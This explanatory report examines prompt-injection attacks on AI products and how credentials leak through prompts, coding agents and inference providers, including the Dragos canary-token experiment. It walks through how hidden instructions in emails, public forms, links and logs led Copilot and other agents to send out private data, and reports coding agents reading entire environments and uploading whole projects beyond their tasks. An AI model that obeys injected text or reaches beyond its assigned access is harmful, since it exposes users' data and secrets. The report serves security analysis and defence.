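Leong's own percentages do not estimate the risk in a real office, and he makes no claim about rates in deployed products. His tools were simulated, and the store held only three documents, two of them the attacker's, so the agent was very likely to find them. On a shared drive with thousands of files, a planted document might never come up in a search.

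### What researchers have demonstrated

Laboratory studies test models, often with simulated tools. Security firms also attack finished products, usually in their own accounts with invented data, and then tell the vendor. These demonstrations prove that an attack was possible, but they don't show how often it would succeed across customers or whether anyone else had discovered it.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the AI security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is among the best-known cases. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions, and leak private data through the address of an image. People called it a zero-click attack because the employee did not need to open the email, though they did have to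 use Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed similar weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two products companies use to build their own agents. An attacker could submit text through a public form, such as an enquiry form, and the agent that processed it could then send corporate data out. Both companies have patched the flaws, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Public forms are a difficult case for employers because they are meant to accept text from strangers.

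Another Copilot flaw came to light in August 2026. Varonis, which also found the one-click flaw in Atlassian's Rovo, discovered that a specially prepared link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt without the user's consent. The flaw affected the personal version and Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract data from connected applications and leave false material in Copilot's memory, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*. Varonis found the flaw partly by asking Copilot questions. Microsoft patched it the same month.

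| Product | Disclosed | How the attacker's text arrived | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | Email | Fixed |
| Copilot Studio and Agentforce | April 2026 | Public form | Patched by both companies |
| Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot | August 2026 | Web link | Patched in August 2026 |

A patch removes only the route that the researchers reported. Microsoft appears in every row of the table, and the injected text arrived in a different way each time. Freestone describes another case from April 2026, in which Noma Security got instructions into activity logs that were later read by an AI assistant from Grafana, a maker of monitoring software. Few administrators would expect an outsider to be able to write to a log. Grafana has patched that flaw too.

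News coverage sometimes groups prompt injection with other faults in AI products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July. In the first case, Manifold Security found that a browser extension could fake a user's click and start a built-in task in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's Gmail. The flaw is serious, but it arose because Claude for Chrome accepted a fake click, which its developers can fix with an ordinary check. The model did not mistake an attacker's text for an instruction, as it does in prompt injection.

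Incident databases can make it hard to tell a demonstration from a crime. The OECD's monitor classes both of its cases as "incidents", and a language model wrote the explanations. According to the explanation for Copilot Studio and Agentforce, the flaws were exploited in practice, but the entry credits Capsule with the discovery and names no victim. In the explanation for Copilot, the demonstration counts as harm that has occurred "or at least a direct pathway to harm". Anyone who used such entries to measure how often criminals steal data through prompt injection would be counting researchers' work.

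### Evidence of criminal use

According to Freestone, researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported in late April 2026 that attackers had used indirect prompt injection against AI systems in real use, hiding instructions in web pages, documents and emails. Freestone says the attacks led to data exfiltration, credential theft and requests to servers the attackers controlled, and concludes that attacks shown in the laboratory now also happen in the workplace.

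Freestone's article supports a weaker conclusion. He names no organisation that lost data, and does not report how many agents followed the instructions or how much data leaked. He is also an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data-protection products, and he recommends the kind of control such companies provide. Some of his evidence concerns jailbreaking, including success rates of about 88% on models from 2023. An employer cannot use those figures to estimate how often a planted web page will fool a current agent.

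Researchers who search the web for planted instructions can show only that someone attempted an attack. They normally cannot see inside the companies whose agents visited the pages, so they cannot tell whether an agent followed the instructions or had any private data to send.

The victims may not know either, because an agent can leak data and still give a harmless-looking answer, as it usually did in the experiment by Lan and colleagues. A company could find the theft in its network records, but only if it kept them and someone checked. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare. Security teams' work on prevention may also partly explain the small number, as OWASP believes, but we can't tell from incident counts alone how much is due to prevention and how much to undetected thefts.

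By August 2026 there were signs of more organised interest, with Underhill (2026) reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This is better evidence of intent than a stray instruction on a web page, which might be a prank or a researcher's test, because people rarely build tools they do not expect to use. Ready-made tools could also let less skilled attackers make many more attempts, which can produce victims even if few succeed. But developing a tool does not establish that anyone has stolen data with it. Confirming that would require a named victim, or network records that connect an injected instruction to data leaving the company.

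## How do passwords and API keys get into prompts, and how often?

Credentials get into prompts when people paste or upload them, or when an AI tool reads them while doing a task. Probably well under 1% of the prompts people send to chatbots contain credentials, though the counts are old and imperfect. The rate could be much higher for coding agents because they read far more text than their users type, but there is little good data on them.

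### Pasting code, logs and settings

People typically disclose credentials while trying to fix something that doesn't work. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, a blog post from a company that sells secret-scanning software, gives the example of a developer whose program keeps getting a 401 error from an online service. The error means the service did not accept the program's credentials. The developer pastes the failing request, including the API key, into a chat to ask why. The key is hard to leave out here because the developer suspects it is the problem.

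Credentials are harder to notice in logs and settings files. A log is a program's record of what it has done, and a carelessly written program may include the passwords it used. Someone who wants help with the error on the last line may paste in all 300 lines without reading them. In a settings file, the password is often in the middle of a long database address. People who never write code can make the same mistake, for instance by asking for a summary of an email thread in which a colleague once shared the login for a supplier's website.

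### Uploading files and screenshots

An upload includes everything in the file, including pages the user isn't thinking about. A guide for new staff may have a shared password in an appendix, and a spreadsheet may have one on a second sheet. A screenshot captures whatever else is visible on the screen. Software that searches text for credentials will miss a password in a picture unless it converts the picture to text.

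In early 2026, news outlets reported that an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government networks, had put internal documents into a public AI tool. The documents were unclassified but not meant for such tools. The security company Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) calls this a mistake by "a highly trained user" doing routine work. The incident involved documents rather than passwords, but a password in one of those files would have been uploaded too.

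AI tools can also mishandle screenshots. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents published the images, so these figures don't measure how many screenshots employees put into prompts.

### Asking an assistant to log in

Some tasks require a login. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that people deliberately give general-purpose agents their email and calendar passwords, or credit card numbers. They may not realise that a password typed into the chat becomes part of the model's context.

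An agent can also use someone's access without anyone typing a password. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The engineer had already signed in to AWS through a command-line program, so the agent used that login. This is a single anecdote from an early customer of HYPR, which sells a product for controlling agents' access. A search of prompts would miss such a case, because an agent can use a saved login without the credential ever appearing in its context.

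### What coding agents read unasked

A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally runs with the developer's own file permissions and credentials, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* notes. A credential can then reach the model like this:

1. A developer asks the agent to connect an application to a payment service.
2. To find out what the project calls its settings, the agent opens a file named .env, where developers often keep settings for a project.
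3. The file lists the name of each setting and also its value, which may be a password or a key.
4. The software adds the file's contents to the context as a tool result and sends them to the model's provider.
5. Later requests in the same session usually include the file again.

Passwords can also get into prompts through environment variables, which are named values that a computer passes to programs when they start. Developers use these variables to keep passwords out of their code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, any command that prints an environment variable puts its value in the session's transcript as plain text. A written instruction not to read secrets is, in the handbook's words, "a preference, not enforcement".

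Sometimes a key appears in the output of a command that has nothing to do with credentials. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example from agent session logs. A debugging command listed the programs running on a computer, along with the full command that had started each one. One of those commands contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a fallback value, and the key stayed in the transcript for the rest of the session. A scanner that looks only for a setting's name followed by its value could have missed the key because it was inside a longer expression.

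Kevin Roleke tested several coding agents on six software projects in which he had planted realistic secrets. When he asked the agents to look around the code and help set up the project, every agent leaked at least one secret in every project on every run. His request encouraged them to open settings files, so the result does not apply to ordinary tasks. In the project called Canvas, the agents leaked only one secret on average. Roleke suggests this may be because its secrets were spread over several files instead of stored in one .env file.

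A tool may also send out files the model doesn't need to read. Sonar reports that a security researcher caught Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, uploading developers' entire projects to cloud storage. The evidence included a fake API key and a fake database password from a .env file, which appeared unaltered in the agent's network traffic. Both were canary tokens, fake credentials planted so that a leak can be recognised.

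### The November 2026 case

In November 2026, TechRadar reported that a coding assistant had leaked live passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system (Udinmwen, 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*). When the assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the environment variables on the computer. The passwords were for production systems, the ones a business runs on, and the assistant read entire configurations repeatedly over ten sessions.

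Reading everything was unnecessary, because a program that needs one setting can look it up by name. This can happen repeatedly because a new session usually starts with an empty context, so a user's warning on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless the tool saves it. Udinmwen similarly blames agents' lack of institutional memory.

The case shows what can happen, but the headline describes the assistant admitting to the leak, and a model's account of its past actions is generated text that can be wrong. The session logs would be much better evidence. "Leaked" is also ambiguous, since a password can enter a model's context, where it shouldn't be, without reaching a thief.

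TechRadar also tagged the article with NordLayer AI Scout, a product that lets companies monitor the AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had covered the product a month earlier. The tag does not prove that NordLayer supplied the story, but the firm benefits from stories like it.

### What the person shared and what the tool collected

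In the November case, a person asked for a code review and the tool collected the passwords. The division is different for each route:

| Route | What the person chose to share | What the tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting a failed request or a log | The text, perhaps without noticing the credential | Nothing |
| Uploading a file or screenshot | The whole file, usually for the sake of one part | Nothing |
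| Asking an assistant to log in | The password, knowingly | Nothing, though the password stays in the context |
| Writing a key into an agent's instruction file | The key, intended for one project | The key again, whenever the agent reads the file |
| Giving a coding agent a task | Only the task | Settings files, environment variables and command output |

Developers write instruction files to tell coding agents a project's rules, and the agents read them as they work. Radware's *The New .env* found hundreds of public GitHub projects whose developers had left a live password or access key in one of these files. They included working keys for paid AI services and for databases with real data.

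The last row of the table probably accounts for much of what coding agents receive. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions contain about 229,000 prompts typed by users and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt. Many of those calls edit files or search code and would never involve a password, but a company that checks only what its developers type misses most of the places a credential could come from.

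### What the main measurements counted

Most published figures cover sensitive data in general, and credentials are a small part of that. Campus Technology's *Study* reports an analysis by Harmonic Security, a data-protection startup. TechRadar's *Watch out* covers a 2025 report by LayerX, a security firm that Akamai has since bought. Akamai's 2026 report uses LayerX's data. *WildCode Revisited*, an academic paper by Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), looked for credentials specifically.

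| Measurement | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, late 2024 | Business users' prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity | Prompts that might disclose customer, employee, legal, financial or security data, or sensitive code | 8.5% of prompts |
| LayerX, 2025 | Employees of large organisations | AI users who paste any data, and those who paste personal or payment-card data | 77% and 22% of AI users |
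| Akamai and LayerX, 2026 | Workplace AI conversations seen by LayerX | Conversations through personal accounts | 47.11% of conversations |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2023–24 data | 82,843 public ChatGPT conversations containing code | Conversations in which the user supplied a real secret | 84 conversations, or 0.1% |

The results differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Akamai's 47.11% measures how much AI use an employer cannot see, which matters for policy, but a conversation through a personal account may contain nothing sensitive.

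According to LayerX figures reported by TechRadar, 45% of employees used generative AI, and 77% of those users pasted data into it. The data could be anything, including a paragraph from a press release. Only 22% of the users pasted personal or card data. In a company of 1,000 people, that would be 450 AI users, of whom about 350 paste something and about 100 paste personal or card data.

According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees*, 77% of employees paste sensitive company data, but based on TechRadar's figures, about 10% of all employees paste personal or card data. Neither figure is a count of passwords or API keys.

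### From one prompt in ten to half a percent

Harmonic's result can mislead in the same way. Campus Technology's headline says that one in ten AI prompts could expose sensitive data. The exact figure was 8.5%, from the fourth quarter of 2024, and Harmonic divided those prompts as follows:

- customer data, including billing and authentication information: 45.8%
- employee data, such as payroll details: 26.8%
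- legal and financial data: 14.9%
- security data, such as network configurations: 6.9%
- sensitive code, meaning access keys and proprietary source code: 5.6%

Access keys are in the smallest category. Its share of all prompts is:

0.085 × 0.056 = 0.00476, or about 0.48%

That is roughly one prompt in 210. Some of those prompts contained source code but no key, so at most half a percent of prompts contained keys that Harmonic classed as code. Using "one in ten" as the rate for leaked keys would overstate it by a factor of at least 20.

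The limit does not cover every credential. Customer data includes "authentication information", which could mean passwords, and network configurations can also contain passwords. If every customer-data prompt had contained a login, the combined limit would be about 4.4%. The real share must be far lower, since most customer data is not login details, but Harmonic's categories are too broad to show how much lower. The calculation also assumes that Harmonic's software found all the sensitive prompts.

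These data predate the wide use of coding agents. Harmonic later analysed 22.4 million prompts from 2025. A sample that large leaves little room for chance errors, but the results could still be misleading if the companies were unrepresentative or "sensitive" was defined too loosely.

Surveys tend to give much higher percentages than counts of prompts. In one often-quoted survey, 19% of respondents said they had entered login credentials into an AI tool. That figure is hard to interpret without the sample and the exact question. Some respondents may have meant a password for a test system, and some who didn't report entering credentials may have forgotten or preferred not to admit it.

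A very low rate per prompt could still produce the 19% figure. Users in Akamai's data averaged 36 conversations of about five prompts each, or roughly 183 prompts per user. If every user sent that many, and each prompt had the same independent chance of containing a credential, a 0.12% chance would be enough for 19% of users to have disclosed one. Real use is much more uneven. The top 5% of users had at least 144 conversations each, so a few heavy users may account for many of the disclosures.

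### Credentials in public chat logs

Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Of its 837,989 conversations, they examined the 82,843 in which ChatGPT had produced code. They narrowed these down in stages:

1. A search for text patterns typical of secrets matched 1,380 conversations. Many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in later.
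2. A classifier trained to distinguish placeholders from real secrets left 209 conversations.
3. The researchers read those 209 and found actual secrets in 111.
4. In 84 of the 111, the user had supplied the secret. Some users had repeated the same prompt in several conversations, so there were only 34 different keys.

The first stage alone would have given a rate of secrets in 1.7% of the coding conversations, about 16 times the final rate for users. Khanmohammadi and colleagues withheld the keys because some still worked.

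The final count probably misses some credentials. The researchers did not search conversations without code, and a password in an ordinary sentence might not match any of the patterns. The classifier may also have thrown out real secrets along with the placeholders. It was 99.7% accurate on artificial examples, but the researchers caution that it may do worse on real text.

WildChat is also a poor proxy for workplace conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024) explains that WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models, without creating an account, in return for letting their conversations be collected. People who accept those terms may be more careful than employees who believe their chats are private, and may have fewer company passwords to disclose.

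Counts of raw pattern matches can mislead in research on agents too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 matches for API keys from 101 agents. The WildChat result suggests that many of these could be placeholders rather than real keys. A single agent produced 8,118 of the 25,376 possible security problems of all kinds that the scan found, so a few badly configured or unusual agents can dominate a total.

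### Secrets in public code

Some of the largest numbers in news coverage come from published code, where secrets are easier to count than in private prompts. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can tell it not to ask again. Claude Code then saves the approved command, including any password it contains, in a settings file that some developers publish with their code.

The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Apiiro also found 1,122 public copies of Claude Code's settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in those files, and says Apiiro found another 1,160 elsewhere, including in stored chat transcripts. Those add up to 2,282, not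 2,539, so InfoQ seems to have confused files with secrets.

Another security firm, Lakera, looked for the same file in about 46,500 packages on npm, a site where developers share JavaScript code. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that 428 packages contained the file and that 33 of the files, or one in 13, held live credentials. Those 33 files were in 30 packages, or about one in 1,550 of all the packages Lakera checked.

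GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, found secrets in 3.2% of public code changes made with Claude Code's help in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool for the gap. Developers who use Claude Code may differ from others, for example in how often they work with services that need keys.

A credential in a saved command has probably been in the model's context, because the model usually writes the commands. So these studies are good evidence that coding agents handle real credentials. They cannot give a rate per prompt, because they count only the credentials that someone later published.

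### What independent data would add

Harmonic, LayerX, Akamai and GitGuardian all sell products that detect or prevent leaks. That does not make their numbers false, and few other organisations can see inside company prompts. But they decide what counts as sensitive, and a broad definition produces a more alarming number. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes one such count of exposed credentials as "a vendor measurement, not a census", and notes that the result depends on which secrets the software can recognise, how the firm treats duplicates and whether it checks that a credential still works.

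The companies in these samples may also be unusual. Those that buy monitoring software might be more careful than average, or might have bought it after a leak, so the figures could be too high or too low.

An independent study could sample prompts from randomly chosen companies and report credentials separately from other sensitive data. It could count each key once, ask the owner whether it was live, and record whether a person or a tool put it in the prompt. Researchers could start with public collections such as *SWE-chat*, which logs tool calls as well as typed prompts, although the developers it covers are early adopters who chose to make their sessions public.

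Coding agents will be the hardest to measure. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that scans of stored code miss secrets in unsaved temporary output. It also finds a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic working conditions. To count the secrets in temporary output, researchers would have to record what enters the agent's context while it runs and protect that record carefully, since it would contain the same live passwords.

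## What happens to a credential after it enters a prompt?

A credential in a prompt reaches every company that handles the request, and any of them may keep a copy. Some copies last only for the seconds it takes to produce an answer, while others stay in chat histories, logs or datasets for years. In an experiment published in November 2026, thieves took keys from prompts and tried some of them within hours, so deleting the data after 30 days would have been too late.

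### The route of a pasted key

When a developer pastes an API key into an AI tool and submits the prompt, the key goes from the developer's device to the company that makes the application. That company may run the model itself, or it may send the prompt to an inference provider, which runs models on its own servers for other businesses. Some applications use a router, a service such as OpenRouter that connects customers to many providers and chooses one for each request. The provider may be a reseller that passes the request to another company.

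Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between these companies, but each one normally decrypts it on arrival. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, points out that every company on the route can therefore see the entire prompt and response. The key is usually sent again with each new question in the conversation, and a router may choose a different provider each time.

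| Where the key is | Who may be able to read it | How long it may stay |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's device | Other users of the device, and some browser add-ons | Until someone deletes the file or transcript |
| The application | Authorised staff at the software company, and often the employer's administrators | Usually as long as the chat history |
| A router or reseller | Whoever operates it | Depends on what the operator logs |
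| The inference provider | Authorised staff, and any intruder | From a few seconds to the end of the provider's retention period |
| A collection for testing, review or training | Engineers, reviewers and contractors | Months or years |
| A shared link or published dataset | Anyone who finds it | Indefinitely, because others can copy it |

A prompt can leak before it reaches any AI company. According to SC Media, free browser add-ons for tasks such as blocking adverts may be intercepting the functions a browser uses to send and receive data, which would let them copy whole conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. The AI expert Lee S. Dryburgh found such conversations in a searchable database whose owner sells access. He ran 205 searches and retrieved about 490 different prompts from at least 435 people, on subjects that included their health and immigration status. Dryburgh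 was looking for sensitive material, so his results cannot show how common such material is. An add-on that copies whole conversations will also copy any passwords in them, and the employer's contract with the AI provider does not cover the add-on.

An employee may also not know which company runs the model. The notes and documents program Notion has an AI assistant. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that intruders exposed some Notion AI chats when they got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Few people typing into Notion would have thought that Fireworks had their data.

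### What providers promise to delete

Providers' terms depend mainly on the type of account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms in late 2025 were typical, but both companies revise them, so an employer should check the current version.

| | Consumer account | Business account or API |
|---|---|---|
| Use for training | OpenAI used chats unless the user opted out. Anthropic asked each user to choose. | Neither company used the data by default. |
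| Retention | Saved chats stayed until the user deleted them, and the companies then generally took up to 30 days to erase them. Anthropic could keep data for up to five years if the user allowed training. | OpenAI kept API prompts for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. Some customers could arrange zero data retention. |

An employee who pastes the same text into a company ChatGPT account and a personal one gives OpenAI different permissions each time, because the two accounts have different terms.

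The ordinary retention periods have exceptions. Both companies could keep a conversation longer, and authorised staff could read it, if an automated check flagged it as breaking the rules. Rating an answer could also send the company the whole conversation as feedback. Courts can override a deletion promise too. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September.

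Users can also publish a chat themselves, because many chatbots let them create a link that gives anyone who has it access to the conversation without logging in. If an employee shares a debugging session with a colleague this way, the link also exposes any key pasted into the chat. Shared chats can also reach search engines. In February 2024, dozens of Google Gemini chat pages appeared in search results. In mid-2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, after people discovered private details in some of them.

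### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store prompts or responses after processing them. It removes the logs that a later intruder could search. But the provider still has to read the prompt to answer it, and an intruder already on the server can copy the prompt then.

A zero-retention promise also covers only the company that makes it. If an application promises zero retention but sends prompts through a router to a provider that keeps logs, the prompts are still logged. Conversely, a chat application may use a zero-retention provider but save conversations on its own systems so that users can see their past chats.

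An administrator who turns off training on OpenRouter may still be sending prompts to companies that store them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, that setting excludes only providers that train on customers' data. Another setting excludes providers that may store data, but the default allows them. Customers who want only zero-retention routes have to request those separately.

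### The Dragos experiment

Customers usually can't check whether a provider keeps its promises, because the logs are on the provider's computers. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, found a way to test those promises from outside. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 19 November 2026) describes how his team planted canary tokens in prompts and waited for somebody to use them.

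From July to November 2026, the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web links and credentials, including AWS keys. The keys worked but opened only empty accounts where Dragos recorded all activity. Since each secret existed in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could match each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

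Dragos also wanted to know which companies' systems the prompts passed through. It used two techniques:

- Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address and the time.
- Some requests contained small mistakes. When a provider returned an error, each router wrapped it in a message of its own, so the final error message exposed the chain of companies.

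The team traced about 2,000 routes. KBY Technologies reports that several hundred of them included a system Dragos could not identify. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the same result as several hundred unidentified systems, rather than routes that included one. Either way, many prompts passed through computers whose owners the customer could not have named.

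#### Three providers with intruders

Attackers were stealing data from at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Dragos did not name the providers.

In the largest breach, the attacker took about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, all to the same provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got every request sent in those periods. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived.

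The attacker tested some of the keys within hours. According to The Hacker News, whoever had them then looked for stored files and further secrets in the AWS accounts. They also tried to add new users to keep access if the owner cancelled the stolen key. The stolen keys led to tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The accounts were empty, but the providers had been handling real customers' prompts at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those prompts too.

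In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Someone used secrets from two of the three providers on a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker broke into both.

#### Resellers who read the prompts

Some of the leaks did not require a break-in. One marketplace for AI computing sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers there who offered cheap access to models, switched on logging and collected customers' prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France took passwords from two prompts, tried to log in by hand, and later tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

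One of those AWS keys had gone through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this. Even a customer who had read the router's privacy policy carefully might not have known that a stranger in France could see the prompts.

#### Links that somebody kept

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. They fetched the links from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. They also fetched links from prompts that Dragos sent to US companies that resell the lab's models.

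A computer fetching a link does not prove that a person read the prompt. Security software often visits links to check for malicious pages. Dragos recorded large US providers returning to links, and one was still doing so more than two months after a single request. These visits do show that some system had kept the link.

People were involved in at least one case. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the full link must have found it in stored data. That person may have been reading a saved copy of the full prompt, as The Hacker News and KBY Technologies both conclude, or a log that contained only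 the link.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Researchers had flagged some of those providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

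OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular tests, and will require validation before any of the 125 endpoints regains its zero-retention status. It had presented those endpoints to customers as zero-retention, so regular testing would be a considerable improvement. OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

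Several companies have described their own incidents. In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) collected the accounts from Together AI, Phala and Novita. The other two rows of the table come from *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* and NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026).

| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
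| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent more requests than intended to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, where third parties may have read or stored them | Some requests for MiniMax models; Novita gave no dates |
| MiniMax | Its security system extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and visited some of them | Included requests marked for zero retention |
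| NEAR AI | An intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs its models | Requests on one server on 8 November, including those in "confidential mode" |

One of Together AI's own coding agents put an access token into a public code project, and the token gave access to a private store of prompt samples. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected the samples for routine software testing, and that they included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. An outsider searched the samples for secrets and tested the ones they found, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Together AI has since made zero retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

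NEAR AI's report shows that a key can end up in a log as well as in a prompt. Two customers' keys for its cloud service were exposed in logs, and NEAR AI cancelled them. The intruder could also have watched requests as they were processed. A deletion policy doesn't stop an intruder from watching live requests or stealing logs that haven't been deleted yet.

The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose systems exposed users' data even when they had opted out of storage. In an explanation published on 24 November, MiniMax said that its logs had recorded only links and internet addresses, and that it had found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties, apart from visits to the links. It has deleted the recorded links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

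If MiniMax is also the lab in Moore's post, its explanation could account for much of what Dragos saw. An employee investigating the report could have found the full link in a security log, which would explain the message on Feishu. Even then, the company would have stored part of a prompt for weeks despite a zero-retention flag. Many file-sharing services create links that open a document for anyone who has them, so a stored link can work as a credential.

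Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and to cancel the keys.

### What the results mean for an ordinary employer

The experiment is strong evidence that people steal credentials from prompts and use them. Nobody could have guessed the planted keys, and Dragos put each key in only one place. The experiment is stronger evidence than a survey, or than an unexplained login to a customer's account, where the thief might have got the password elsewhere.

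It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. About 200 stolen keys out of nearly two million prompts is 0.01%, but that isn't the risk per prompt, because Dragos chose which services to test and when. At the worst-affected provider, the attacker took every request during certain periods. A company could therefore have had anything from none to all of its requests stolen, depending on which provider it used and when.

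The method can also miss thefts, because a canary token raises an alarm only when somebody uses it. A thief who wanted source code or customer records could have copied the same prompts and ignored the keys, and one who is saving the keys for later has not yet set off an alarm.

For most employers, the biggest limitation of Dragos's findings is that the marketplace sellers and undisclosed forwarding it found do not represent a direct business contract with a large AI company. With a direct contract, the employer knows which company receives the prompt and can hold it to specific terms. Dragos describes direct use of a first-tier provider as the option with the least exposure, although a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still leak the data.

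But an employer may be using the riskier routes without having chosen them. A small software supplier can cut its costs by sending customers' requests through a router, and a developer can connect a coding agent to a cheap model in a few minutes. It is useful to ask a supplier which companies receive the prompt, and then which of them have promised zero retention. Asking only about the supplier's own policy leaves out the part of the route where Dragos found the thefts.

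### What training data adds

For a chatbot to learn a user's password and repeat it to a stranger, as many people worry it will, the provider would have to use the conversation for training, its filters would have to miss the password, and the model would have to memorise the exact string. Someone would then have to get the model to produce it and recognise that it was real. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a random key pasted into one private chat may appear only once.

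Training also takes months, so the owner has time to cancel the key before a model containing it is released. The conversations collected for training are probably a greater danger than the trained model, because they contain the key exactly as the user typed it and anyone with access can search them. Together AI's samples were for testing, but they show how such a collection can leak.

Some collections are public from the start. Truffle Security, which makes secret-scanning software, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 8,594 database logins and 349 GitHub access tokens. Of those tokens, 223 let the holder change code.

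Truffle checked that the credentials worked, so this count is better than one based on text patterns alone. But working credentials don't always give access to anything valuable. Most of the database names suggested tutorials and side projects, and a typical MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. A few cases were much more serious, including a database of 617.7 gigabytes, the largest found, and a login linked to a US defence contractor.

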